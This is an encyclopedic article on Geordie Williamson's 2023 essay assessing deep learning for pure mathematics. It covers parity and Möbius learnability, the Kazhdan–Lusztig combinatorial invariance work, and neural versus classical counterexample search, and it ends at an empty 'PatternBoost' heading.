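# Geordie Williamson's 2023 assessment of deep learning as a tool for pure mathematics

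## The essay, its claims and its rules for choosing a problem

*Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) is an essay by Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that fits large neural networks to examples. Williamson asks what a mathematician in a field such as algebra, topology or number theory can expect from it. He answers that it had helped in a few places, but that this took a good deal of effort.

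Williamson has directed the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute since 2018 and has been a consultant to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since 2020. His field is representation theory, which studies abstract symmetries by turning them into matrices. His work with DeepMind led to a paper in *Nature* in December 2021, which the essay draws on, so he had a stake in the field he was assessing. In early 2022 he ran a course with Joel Gibson and Georg Gottwald, *Machine Learning for the Working Mathematician*, whose notebooks contain several of the small experiments the essay describes.

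The essay began as a lecture at a symposium that the Fields Institute in Toronto held in honour of the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh. Venkatesh had asked for a conference on what new technology would mean for mathematics, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022). Williamson spoke on 18 October 2022 under the title *What can the working mathematician expect from deep learning?* (2022), and in his abstract he already called the impact on mathematics "modest". When he repeated the talk in Los Angeles in February 2023, he wrote "modest at best". ChatGPT had come out between the two talks. He posted the essay in April 2023, and the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published it in 2024 (volume 61, pages 271–286).

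### What Williamson claimed

Four of the essay's claims describe the state of things in early 2023:

- Deep learning's effect on pure mathematics had been "modest". Williamson contrasts this with industry, the sciences and applied mathematics, where he thought the effect very large.
- Reasoning was "a central unsolved problem in artificial intelligence". Since mathematics depends on reasoning above all, he saw it as a litmus test of what AI can and cannot do.
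- The tools do not work "out of the box". They take expertise, and a mathematician does best to find a collaborator who has it.
- Applications so far supported the thesis that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive, or "system 1", parts of mathematics. System 1 is a psychologists' term for fast, automatic judgement, as opposed to slow deliberation. Williamson had in mind spotting patterns, as in his own work with DeepMind on polynomials attached to permutations; guessing where a counterexample might lie, as in Adam Wagner's search among graphs; and choosing which part of a calculation to do next.

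Williamson also thought it likely that large language models (LLMs) and proof assistants would work well together "in the near future". An LLM is a very large neural network trained on text and code, and a proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. He thought very large models would probably play a greater role in mathematical research, and he sensed significant potential in deep learning once somebody had found the right tools.

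Williamson gives no dates or probabilities for these forecasts, so one can check whether they came true but can hardly judge whether he was too bold or too timid. The descriptions need a different test, because a breakthrough in 2026 would not change how modest the effect was in 2023. The claim about system 1 falls between a forecast and a description. Williamson words it as a thesis that the evidence *so far* supports, so later evidence could count against the thesis without undermining his reading of the early applications.

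Williamson makes both forecasts about very large models in Remark 1.1, near the start, where he calls ChatGPT and similar models "the elephant in the room". He then sets the subject aside: "In this article I will ignore these questions entirely." The essay covers only what mathematicians can do without access to such models, so its practical advice concerns fairly small networks that a mathematician trains for one problem. It does not assess the LLMs that, as Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) recounts, were solving some very hard problems by the summer of 2026. However, Williamson's claims about reasoning apply to AI as a whole, including LLMs, so the exclusion does not cover them.

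### Neural networks and training

In the plain form that Williamson uses, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. It alternates two operations. One is an affine linear map, which multiplies the list by a matrix and adds a fixed list of constants. The other applies the function f(x) = max(0, x), known as ReLU, to each entry, so that negative entries become zero and the rest stay as they are. A network with three affine maps computes

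A₃(f(A₂(f(A₁(x))))).

The numbers in the affine maps are the network's weights. The intermediate lists are its hidden layers, and the network's designer chooses their lengths.

Without f, the affine maps would collapse into a single affine map, and such a map cannot do much. Take the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For any affine map a + bx₁ + cx₂, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the values at (0,1) and (1,0). For exclusive-or the sums are 0 and 2, so no affine map will serve. Two ReLU units are enough, because

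max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 on the other two inputs.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand in this way for a serious problem. They start out random, and training adjusts them. Suppose a mathematician wants to approximate some function and already knows its value at many points. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the known values, for instance by the average squared difference. The loss varies smoothly enough with the weights to have a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

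new weights = old weights − (step size) × (gradient of the loss).

This procedure is called gradient descent. With large data sets, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, so it takes less computation. Williamson illustrates the process with a network that has one output. The network's function consists of flat pieces, each over its own region of the input space. During training, the pieces tilt as a line of best fit does, while regions move, vanish or appear.

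The mathematician also holds back some of the known values. The network's error on these values shows whether it has learned the function or only memorised the examples. Williamson finds it surprising that many networks do well on new inputs even though they have enough weights to memorise all their training data.

### Four rules of thumb

A large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Williamson warns against hearing this as "neural nets can learn anything", since some functions are much easier to learn in practice than others. Engineers designed these tools for jobs like recognising handwritten digits, and a function from pure mathematics may look nothing like that. He gives four rules for choosing a problem:

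1. The function should be noise-stable, meaning that its value seldom changes when its input changes slightly. A photograph of a cat with some grain added is still a photograph of a cat.
2. The input should be high-dimensional. Networks are most useful where older methods such as Fourier series break down because there are too many variables, and where that is the source of the difficulty rather than some inherent complexity of the function.
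3. The numbers should stay within a fixed bounded range all the way through the network. Software often assumes inputs in the unit cube, that is, every entry between 0 and 1.
4. Details matter. The size and design of the network, the starting weights and the step size can each decide the outcome. So can the representation, the way one writes a mathematical object as numbers before it enters the network.

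Williamson qualifies the first rule. Judging a position in the board game Go is not particularly noise-stable, yet Go is one of his examples of what deep learning does well. The rules are a guide to where to look first, and his worked examples show how much each rule explains.

### Parity

The parity function takes m bits and returns 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Exclusive-or is the case m = 2. Parity satisfies the second and third rules, since its inputs already lie in the unit cube and m can be arbitrarily large. It breaks the first rule as badly as a function can, because changing any one bit always changes the answer. By contrast, changing one of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten 6 almost never turns it into another digit.

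For m = 10 there are 1,024 possible inputs. Williamson reports that a plain network can learn parity from a large share of them, such as half, but does not reliably generalise from about 10%. Generalising is hard because each input's ten nearest neighbours, which differ from it by one bit, all have the opposite parity. A method that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs will therefore predict the wrong parity from those neighbours.

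The example is awkward for mathematicians because parity is so easy to define. A short definition doesn't mean that a network will learn a function easily, and Williamson adds that many simple functions in pure mathematics resemble parity.

### Descent sets

The next example uses permutations to illustrate the fourth rule. A permutation x of the numbers 1 to n can be written as the list (x(1), …, x(n)). Its right descent set consists of the positions i where x(i) > x(i+1). Its left descent set is the right descent set of the inverse permutation.

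For x = (3,1,4,2), subtracting each entry from the one before it gives 2, −3, 2. The first and third differences are positive, so the right descent set is {1,3}. The left descent set is found the same way from the inverse of x. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are in positions 2, 4, 1 and 3 of x, so the inverse is (2,4,1,3). Its differences are −2, 3, −2, so the left descent set is {2}.

A single linear layer can compute the differences, and their signs give the right descent set perfectly. The left descent set has no apparent shortcut like this. Williamson trained a network with hidden layers of 500 and 100 units on permutations of 35 numbers. It learned to predict right descent sets with high accuracy after a few seconds. Even after long training, the same network struggled to predict a single left descent set correctly. Using a smaller n and training for longer helped, but left descent sets remained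 much harder to predict.

He then represented each permutation as a matrix, an n × n grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and column, marking which number stands in which position. With these matrices as input, the difference between left and right disappeared, because inverting a permutation only flips its matrix across the diagonal. A plain network's design does not depend on the order of its inputs, so the two tasks become the same task with the inputs shuffled. The matrix input is longer, with 1,225 numbers instead of 35.

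Whether a function is noise-stable also depends partly on how its input is written down, so the first rule is hard to apply until one has settled the representation. Swapping the values 2 and 3 in (3,1,4,2) gives (2,1,4,3), which changes two entries by 1 each, about the smallest change possible. The right descent set is still {1,3}, but the left one has gone from {2} to {1,3}. In general, swapping the values i and i+1 always changes whether i belongs to the left descent set, but it affects the right descent set only if the two values are neighbours in the list. For a random permutation of 35 numbers, the chance of that is 2 in 35. So when the permutation is written this way, its left descent set behaves rather like parity.

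### Charton's eigenvalue experiment

Williamson's last introductory example shows that the choice of training data can matter as much as the representation. Charton (2021) trained transformers, the network design behind language models, on nine linear algebra problems and reached accuracies above 90% on all of them. A transformer turns one sequence of symbols into another. In the eigenvalue problem, the input was a symmetric matrix (5 × 5 in Williamson's account) with its entries written as symbols, and the output was a list of its eigenvalues. Nothing in the set-up indicated that the symbols for 3.14 and 3.13 stood for nearby numbers, or for numbers at all.

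Charton first trained transformers on Wigner matrices, whose entries are independent random numbers, but they did poorly on matrices with only positive eigenvalues. Transformers trained on matrices whose eigenvalues follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often, could handle these matrices even though the training set contained none. In Charton's follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), accuracy on them reached 100%, which he took to rule out that transformers merely interpolate between memorised examples. *Understanding and Relaxing the Limitations of Transformers for Linear Algebra* instead describes existing transformers for these tasks as "statistical interpolators" that do badly on kinds and sizes of matrix they weren't trained on, and it proposes a redesigned model that does better. Its tests were harder than Charton's because they also varied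 the size of the matrices. Charton's result is real, but it is weak evidence that a transformer has found a general method for computing eigenvalues.

### Parity and the Möbius function in later work

Theorists have since proved a good part of what Williamson reported about parity from experience. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which need only k + 1 units to express the parity of k bits exactly. They proved that a standard form of gradient descent, with random starting weights and a little random noise at each step, will not learn this function unless the number of steps or some other parameter, such as the network's width, grows exponentially with k. For nearly all choices of weights, the gradient is so small that the noise swamps it and the weights move almost at random. Older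 theorems showed only that each algorithm fails on some parity function, whereas this one covers the parity of all the bits, the case in the essay.

The theorem's probability bound gives no information for ten bits. With ten bits the network can fit the training examples but fails on the rest, while with very many bits training stalls. Bad local minima need not cause this stall. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a different kind of model, a tree-shaped network of tensors, in which parity has no bad local minima. Progress from a half-learned state can still be very difficult, because the loss slopes down only slightly, and the slope shrinks as the number of bits grows.

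The Möbius function μ(n) of number theory also depends on parity. It is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number. Williamson reports that attempts to train a network on it in the Sydney course in 2022 had little success.

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, tried again with transformers of about ten million weights. He gave them each number n, up to 10¹³, as its remainders on division by the first hundred primes. The transformers predicted μ(n) correctly 51% of the time, against 39% for always guessing 0. All of the gain came from recognising numbers with a square factor, and the models could not distinguish μ = 1 from μ = −1. About 81% of odd numbers have no square factor, compared with only about 41% of even numbers, so a guess based on little more than whether n is even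 does nearly as well as the transformers. Lowry-Duda ended with the challenge of training a model, on inputs that a computer can work out quickly, to distinguish 1 from −1 more than 51% of the time.

Pozdnyakov (2026) proved in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* that a fully connected network of any depth and width, trained by noisy gradient descent for a realistic number of steps, will almost surely predict the function no appreciably better than always answering 0, once the inputs are long enough. The proof covers inputs represented as remainders modulo many primes or as digits in a prime base. Pozdnyakov notes that these assumptions are easy to avoid, for example with a transformer that learns its own encoding of the digits, but he expects that to fail as well.

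Transformers can learn parity more easily if they write out intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split the parity of many bits into a tree of two-bit parities and trained a one-layer transformer to produce every node of the tree. When the training data include the right answer at each node, a single step of gradient descent is enough. Without those answers, the problem is as hard as before. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, found a similar gap in how well transformers generalise. Their bound on the error grows linearly with the number of bits if the model writes out steps, and exponentially if it does not. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), training begins with written steps and gradually blanks them out, until the model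 does the work internally.

The rule about noise still holds for a small network that goes straight from input to answer, and it now rests on proofs as well as experience. For a model that works in steps, the rule applies to each step rather than to the whole function. Parity becomes easy for such a model because each step involves only two bits. This helps only when the person training the model knows the steps. The obvious way to compute μ(n) is to factor n, and Lowry-Duda notes that no known algorithm does much better, so nobody has a short list of steps to supply for the Möbius function.

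## Training a network to suggest a conjecture

The essay's main research example comes from Williamson's own field. He and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, then examined it for clues to a formula. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, by Davies, Veličković and colleagues, reported this work and a result about knots in *Nature* in December 2021.

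### Bruhat graphs and Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

An inversion of a permutation is a pair of entries in which the larger comes before the smaller. The Bruhat graph has one vertex for each permutation of 1 to n. An edge runs from one permutation to another if swapping two entries of the first gives the second and increases the number of inversions. The Bruhat interval from x to y contains every permutation on a path from x to y. Its length is the number of inversions of y minus the number of inversions of x.

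Two intervals of length 3 already look different:

- Paths from 1234 to 2341 begin with a step to 2134, 1324 or 1243 and continue through 2314, 1342 or 2143. With its two ends the interval has eight permutations, joined like the corners of a cube.
- Paths from 1324 to 3412 can begin with a step to any of four permutations: 1342, 1423, 2314 and 3124. There are four more on the next level (1432, 2413, 3142 and 3214), which makes ten in all.

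The Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial P(x,y) is a polynomial in a variable q, attached to the interval from x to y. These polynomials connect the singularities of certain geometric spaces, called Schubert varieties, with the representations of Lie algebras. Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026), in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, give the standard definition. P(x,x) is 1. If the interval has length ℓ > 0, the degree of P(x,y) is less than ℓ/2, and

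q^ℓ · P(x,y)(1/q) − P(x,y)(q) = the sum of R(x,z) · P(z,y) over every z in the interval except x.

The R(x,z) are auxiliary polynomials. A recursion computes them from the permutations, by swapping a pair of consecutive values in both at each stage. They equal q − 1 for intervals of length 1 and (q − 1)² for length 2, and for both of the intervals above the recursion gives (q − 1)³. The degree bound forces P to be 1 whenever the length is at most 2. So the sum for the interval from 1234 to 2341 is

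3(q − 1) + 3(q − 1)² + (q − 1)³ = q³ − 1,

and for the interval from 1324 to 3412 it is

4(q − 1) + 4(q − 1)² + (q − 1)³ = q³ + q² − q − 1.

Because of the degree bound, the two terms on the left of the defining equation share no powers of q, so the coefficients of the high powers determine P. The coefficient of q³ is the constant term of P, and the coefficient of q² is the coefficient of q in P. The polynomials are therefore 1 and 1 + q.

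For long intervals, the recursion takes a lot of work and reveals little about the result. Facts about these polynomials are hard to extract from it. For example, their positivity conjecture dates from 1979, but Ben Elias and Williamson proved it only in 2014, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*.

### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

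Lusztig, in about 1983, and Dyer, in 1987, independently conjectured that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval. If one can match the permutations in two Bruhat intervals so that the order relations agree, the two polynomials should be equal, even though the recursion for R uses the permutations themselves. The conjecture covers all Coxeter groups, which are groups generated by reflections. The most familiar examples are the symmetric groups, which are groups of permutations. Williamson remarks that, to the best of his knowledge, the conjecture was "born of pure empiricism", meaning that people noticed the pattern in examples and had no theory that predicted it.

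A more optimistic version of the conjecture is that some recipe computes the polynomial from the unlabelled graph. The original conjecture would be satisfied by an enormous table of graphs and their polynomials, but nobody could learn such a table from a sample. If a network predicts the polynomials of graphs that were not in its training data, that is therefore evidence for a recipe.

Williamson also saw a resemblance to image recognition. The network has to turn a Bruhat graph, which is easy to define but complicated to look at, into a polynomial that is usually short despite being hard to define. Labelling a photograph similarly turns a large, intricate input into a simple answer.

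### The experiment

The team used a graph neural network, which attaches a list of numbers to each vertex and repeatedly updates each list from those of the neighbouring vertices, using the same rule everywhere. The result does not depend on the order in which the vertices are listed, which suits a conjecture about the graph's shape alone.

The training set contained about 20,000 Bruhat graphs. For each graph, the network gave a probability distribution over the possible coefficients of q, q², q³ and q⁴. It did not need to predict the constant term, which is always 1, and no higher powers occurred in the data. After less than a day of training, it was right about 98% of the time.

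Williamson calls this "reasonable evidence" that there is some way of reliably guessing the polynomial from the graph, which seems fair. The 98% accuracy is hard to judge because Williamson doesn't say how often one would be right by always guessing the most common coefficients. No accuracy figure could establish the conjecture, since a single pair of intervals with the same graph but different polynomials would refute it. But the experiment made it more plausible that a search for a recipe would succeed, and it gave the team a trained network to examine.

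### From saliency to a formula

A trained network is a long list of weights, and reading a rule off them is notoriously difficult. The team used saliency analysis, which measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Since a ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, one can take its derivative with respect to each input number. The inputs with the largest derivatives influence the answer most. Williamson notes that this simple form of the method is apparently very brittle in real-world applications.

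For a given Bruhat graph, the method picks out a subgraph that mattered most for the prediction. Many of these subgraphs looked like hypercubes. A hypercube is the graph whose vertices are strings of bits, with an edge between strings that differ in one bit; the interval from 1234 to 2341 is the three-dimensional case. Another clue, reported in the *Nature* paper, was that edges for swaps involving 1 or n appeared in the important subgraphs more often than expected, although the network had not been told which swap any edge stood for.

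Working from these hints, researchers found that they could split a Bruhat interval into an interval from a smaller symmetric group and a part built from hypercubes, and compute the polynomial from the two. Blundell, Buesing, Davies, Veličković and Williamson published the formula in 2022, with a proof that draws on the geometry of Schubert varieties. The proof covers the splitting that comes from the permutations themselves. But an unlabelled graph may contain several splittings of the same general kind, called hypercube decompositions, and the graph alone doesn't show which one the proof covers. The new conjecture is that the formula gives the right polynomial for all of them.

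If the conjecture is true, combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups follows, because one could find any hypercube decomposition in the unlabelled graph, apply the formula, and repeat on the smaller intervals without knowing the permutations. The five researchers checked their conjecture on every Bruhat interval and every hypercube decomposition for permutations of up to seven numbers, and on over a million intervals for eight and nine.

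The training run was a small part of the effort. In slides from 2026, Williamson gives rough times of two weeks, two months and seven months for the stages of the project. In the essay he says only that the conjecture came "after considerable work". The work of 2021–22 produced a more precise conjecture that implies the invariance conjecture, but it proved neither, although a 2026 magazine article says that it proved the invariance conjecture. Mathematicians have since studied hypercubes in Bruhat graphs in their own right, and Williamson and others have looked for large ones with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-searching system.

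### Knots, and whether the network was needed

The other result in the *Nature* paper concerned knots. Davies, Juhász, Lackenby and Tomašev trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that topologists can compute from a diagram of the knot. The inputs were measurements of the hyperbolic geometry of the space around the knot. Saliency analysis showed that the predictions depended almost entirely on three of these measurements, all of which describe the shape of the region close to the knot. The mathematicians combined the three into a single quantity, the "natural slope", which is roughly twice the signature. Their first guess at how far the slope could differ from twice the signature was false, but they then proved a corrected bound that depends on the volume of the space and on how thin it gets.

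Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the *Nature* paper overstated deep learning's contribution. He thought a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough for the knot result. He credited the network with a much larger role in the representation theory result, but regarded this as similar in kind to what experimental mathematicians had been doing for decades.

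Davis's distinction is sound. The knot data formed an ordinary table, with one row per knot and a modest number of columns, and statisticians have many ways to find which columns predict another. The vertices of a Bruhat graph have no fixed names, so they can't serve as columns. One cannot ask, for example, whether "vertex 17" is correlated with the coefficient of q across thousands of graphs. Someone using older methods would first have to think of useful features, and nobody had thought of measuring hypercubes.

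The "murmurations" of elliptic curves also support Davis. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are, and for each prime p one can compute how far the number of solutions modulo p is from the expected value. He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov reported in 2022 that if one averages these differences over many curves of the same rank and similar conductor (a measure of size), the averages rise and fall in a wave as p increases. The discovery grew out of attempts to predict the rank with regression and other simple statistical models, so no deep network was necessary. Number theorists still found the pattern new and surprising, and Nina Zubrilina soon proved a version of it for modular forms. Williamson has since cited murmurations himself. They fit his thesis about spotting patterns but weaken the case that deep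 learning is needed to do it.

Williamson ended his account by asking for further examples in which saliency leads to new conjectures and theorems. One 2025 application addressed Richard Stanley's problem in graph theory of determining which graphs are "e-positive", meaning that a certain algebraic expression recording their colourings has no negative coefficients. In *PatternMiner* (2026), an LLM guides both the training of small models and their interpretation. The paper returns to Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. One LLM-generated proposition shows that if combinatorial invariance fails at length 13, some pair of permutations of twelve numbers must violate a particular inequality. Ruling out such a pair would prove combinatorial invariance for length 13.

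### Partial proofs before and after the network

Mathematicians had proved several cases of the invariance conjecture before anyone trained a network on it. Their main tool was the special matching, which pairs each permutation in an interval with one directly above or below it in a way that respects the order. When an interval that starts at the identity permutation has such a matching, one can compute its R-polynomials from its shape alone. In *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2003), Brenti surveyed a then-recent result on invariance. In 2006, Brenti, Caselli and Marietti proved the conjecture for all intervals that start at the identity, in every Coxeter group. Other intervals may not have a special matching, and the one from 1324 to 3412 has none.

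Mathematicians also made progress by restricting the length of the intervals or the group. In 2006–07, Incitti verified the conjecture for all intervals of length up to 8 in symmetric groups, which is possible because intervals of a given length have only finitely many shapes there. In *Combinatorial invariance conjecture for Ã₂* (2021), Burrull, Libedinsky and Plaza proved it for Ã₂, the group generated by reflections in the lines of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. This was the first proof for an infinite group with non-trivial polynomials.

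After 2021 several groups took up hypercube decompositions. Barkley and Gaetz used them to give a new proof for intervals that start at the identity, then extended the result to a wider class, the elementary intervals. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (Barkley and Gaetz, 2024) proved the 2022 conjecture itself for intervals that start at the identity. Gurevich and Wang related the decompositions to other recursions for the polynomials, and Brenti and Marietti developed the idea for R-polynomials. Barkley and colleagues write that the hypercube approach had "reinvigorated" work on symmetric groups. This is good evidence that the network's hint was valuable, because these specialists had no part in the DeepMind project.

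Their own theorem of January 2026 took a different route, with ideas that Leonardo Patimo had published in 2021. It shows that the coefficient of q depends only on the shape of the interval, in every Coxeter group. To find it, choose some edges of the Bruhat graph and apply one rule: whenever two consecutive edges of a four-sided cycle have been chosen, add the other two. Let g be the smallest number of starting edges from which the rule eventually produces the whole graph. Then

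coefficient of q = (number of permutations one level below the top) − g.

In both of the small intervals above, the three edges of a single path from bottom to top produce everything, and no two edges do, so g = 3. The first interval has three permutations just below the top and the second has four, so the formula gives 0 and 1. These match the coefficients of q in their polynomials, 1 and 1 + q.

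As a corollary, Barkley and colleagues proved the full conjecture for intervals of length up to 6 in arbitrary Coxeter groups, where the previous limit was 4. The polynomials can have a q² term at lengths 5 and 6, so the corollary needed an extra argument. Incitti's work had already covered this range for symmetric groups, where the general conjecture was still open in February 2026.

### The manuscript of October 2026

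A much larger kind of model later produced an attempt at the whole conjecture. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a collection of results by an unreleased internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One manuscript, *Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, presents a proof of the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as number 168 and notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification.

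Caselli and Marietti had a preliminary version of *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026) ready when they heard about OpenAI's claimed proof. For some intervals that lack a special matching, they add permutations at the bottom until one exists, using only the shape of the interval to decide what to add. This gives an algorithm for the polynomials of every interval in a symmetric group whose lowest permutation has at most one inversion, including the one from 1324 to 3412. They consider the approach worthwhile "regardless of the eventual status of the claimed proof". Such an algorithm is also useful because a proof that the shape determines the polynomial need not provide a practical way to compute it.

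A stronger conjecture was still open in November 2026. It rests on Dyer's method of finding R-polynomials by counting paths. The method puts the possible swaps in a suitable order and counts the increasing paths, which are those whose successive swaps follow that order. For example, if the swaps are ordered (12), (13), (23), (14), (24), (34), only one of the six paths from 1234 to 2341 is increasing, the one through 2134 and 2314.

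A flip changes only one intermediate permutation of a path. Paths that can be turned into one another by flips form a flipclass, and the six paths in the example form a single flipclass. The flip conjecture is that the number of increasing paths in each flipclass depends only on its unlabelled structure. For symmetric groups and the other Weyl groups, a family of finite reflection groups that arise from Lie algebras, this would imply combinatorial invariance. The converse does not follow, because invariance fixes the total number of increasing paths of each length in an interval but not how they are divided among the flipclasses.

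Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, proved a first case of an even stronger version. They draw a graph whose vertices are the paths of a flipclass and whose edges are flips. Keeping only the flips at two chosen positions splits this graph into cycles. For Weyl groups, the flipclass has exactly one increasing path if and only if each of these cycles has at most eight edges. In the example, the six paths form a single cycle of six edges, so the theorem correctly gives one increasing path. The LLMs GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 suggested the statement and proof of one theorem in the paper, and a formula that the three mathematicians then proved.

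## Searching for counterexamples and guiding calculations

One counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a computer can often check a candidate in a fraction of a second, but it is hard to know where to look. Williamson had lost many days trying to prove statements that turned out to be false. He hoped that deep learning would one day give mathematicians a "bicycle for the mind", an easy and flexible tool for exploring possible counterexamples. In 2023 he thought that no such tool existed yet, and that a method by the combinatorialist Adam Wagner came closest.

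### Wagner's method

In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, Wagner (2021) treats building a graph as a one-player game in which the player goes through the possible edges in a fixed order and accepts or rejects each one. At each step, a neural network receives two lists of zeros and ones, one marking the edges accepted so far and the other marking the edge under consideration. The network outputs a probability, and the program randomly accepts the edge with that probability. The program then scores the finished graph.

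The network learns by the cross-entropy method:

1. Build a large number of graphs with the current network.
2. Keep the best-scoring tenth or so.
3. Adjust the weights so that the choices behind those graphs become slightly more probable.
4. Repeat.

The method suits conjectures that some quantity stays within a bound for all objects of a certain kind, if the objects are easy to generate and the quantity is quick to compute. A researcher can attack a different conjecture about graphs by changing only the score.

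### The 19-vertex counterexample

Williamson's example is the conjecture that every connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices satisfies

λ + μ − √(n−1) − 1 ≥ 0.

The matching number μ is the largest number of edges one can choose so that no two share a vertex. The other quantity, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring vertices and a 0 for every other pair. For a connected graph, λ is the only number for which one can assign positive weights to the vertices so that, at every vertex, the neighbours' weights add up to λ times the vertex's own weight.

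A star consists of one hub joined to n − 1 leaves. Every edge uses the hub, so μ = 1. Giving each leaf weight 1 and the hub weight √(n−1) shows that λ = √(n−1), so the left side of the inequality is exactly 0. A path on four vertices has μ = 2 and λ ≈ 1.62, which gives about 0.89. A counterexample must give a value below the star's 0, even if only slightly.

Wagner ran the method with 19 vertices, which allow 171 possible edges and about 3 × 10⁵¹ labelled graphs. The sampled graphs soon became sparse and tree-like. After about 5,000 rounds, typically a few hours on an ordinary PC, they settled on a tree with two hubs. Each hub has eight leaves, and one more vertex connects the hubs. Every edge touches a hub, so μ = 2, and λ is √10:

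√10 + 2 − √18 − 1 ≈ −0.08.

Compared with a star, the second hub raises μ by 1 but lowers λ by about 1.08. In smaller graphs, the drop in λ is too small. With seven leaves on each hub, the tree has 17 vertices and λ = 3, so the left side is 0.

Wagner learned afterwards that Dragan Stevanović had already refuted this conjecture with a graph on 600 vertices. The method also helped with open problems. For one conjecture about distances in graphs, several days of training produced a 30-vertex graph that still satisfied the bound, but the best graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a star near the middle. Wagner varied this shape by hand and found a counterexample with 203 vertices. This case fits Williamson's thesis about intuition well, because the network only suggested where a counterexample might lie.

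### Does simpler search do as well?

Several older search methods need no neural network. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to a graph and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, but less often as the search goes on. Tabu search makes the best available change that doesn't undo a recent one, even if it makes the graph worse. Monte Carlo search evaluates a half-built graph by completing it at random many times.

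*New Ramsey Multiplicity Bounds and Search Heuristics* (2022) compares three methods on problems about how few cliques and independent sets a graph can have:

| Graph sought | Tabu search | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 vertices | 1 second | 10 seconds | about 8 minutes |
| 27 vertices | about 30 seconds, but rarely succeeded | 30 seconds | not found in a reasonable time |
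| 192 vertices, highly symmetric | about 1 minute | about 4 minutes | just under 1 hour |

These timings are not a rigorous benchmark, but they come after a fair amount of tuning. The paper's explanation is that a chess or Go player needs a strategy that can answer any move by the opponent, whereas a search for a counterexample has no opponent and needs only one good graph. Learning probabilities for a whole sequence of choices is therefore wasteful.

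In *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Monte Carlo Search*, Roucairol and Cazenave (2022) refuted the conjecture about λ and μ in about a second. They also found a counterexample with 18 vertices, although Wagner had thought the conjecture true up to that size. Its λ + μ is about 5.101, just below the conjectured minimum of 5.123, and deleting one leaf from Wagner's tree gives the same values. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of their method, because they knew Wagner's answer and searched only trees. Their Monte Carlo methods failed on the conjecture about distances. A simple greedy search refuted it in about five minutes, but only after they had redesigned the score to reflect small improvements.

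Their later tests relied less on Wagner's results. In *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Search Algorithms* (2024), Roucairol and Cazenave tested their algorithms on 13 conjectures that the program Graffiti had generated and mathematicians had already refuted. The algorithms refuted 12 of them in seconds. They also refuted an open conjecture, Graffiti 197, with a cycle of 17 vertices, provided that "range" means the largest value minus the smallest, as it usually does. If it means the number of distinct values, as in a later survey, they found no counterexample to Graffiti 197, but a cycle of four vertices refutes another open conjecture, Graffiti 322.

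In *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (2023), Wagner's cross-entropy method falls far behind tabu search as the graphs grow. AlphaZero, a game-playing system that also trains a neural network, does about as well as tabu search when both start from good smaller graphs, so the weakness is in Wagner's method rather than in neural networks generally. His method was the closest thing to a bicycle in 2023, but it was usually slower than methods from the 1980s that are just as easy to adapt to a new score. *AutoGraphForge* (2026) offers simulated annealing, Monte Carlo tree search and a neural network through one interface.

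### Guiding a calculation

A bad guess in a counterexample search wastes time, but it cannot produce a false result if someone checks the final graph. Williamson saw the same advantage in using deep learning to guide calculations with many possible routes. Every route leads to the correct answer, but some are far longer than others.

One example is Buchberger's algorithm, which turns a system of polynomials into a Gröbner basis, a standard form that makes many questions about the system easier to answer. Each step combines two of the polynomials, and the order in which the pairs are chosen affects the running time. Williamson cites work from 2020 in which a trained model chooses the pairs. He also cites Carlos Simpson, who used neural networks to simplify proofs in the classification of nilpotent semigroups. These are sets with an associative multiplication in which every sufficiently long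 product is zero. In a third project, a network predicted how long it would take to compute periods, which are integrals attached to a geometric shape. The researchers used these predictions to compute periods more efficiently.

### PatternBoost

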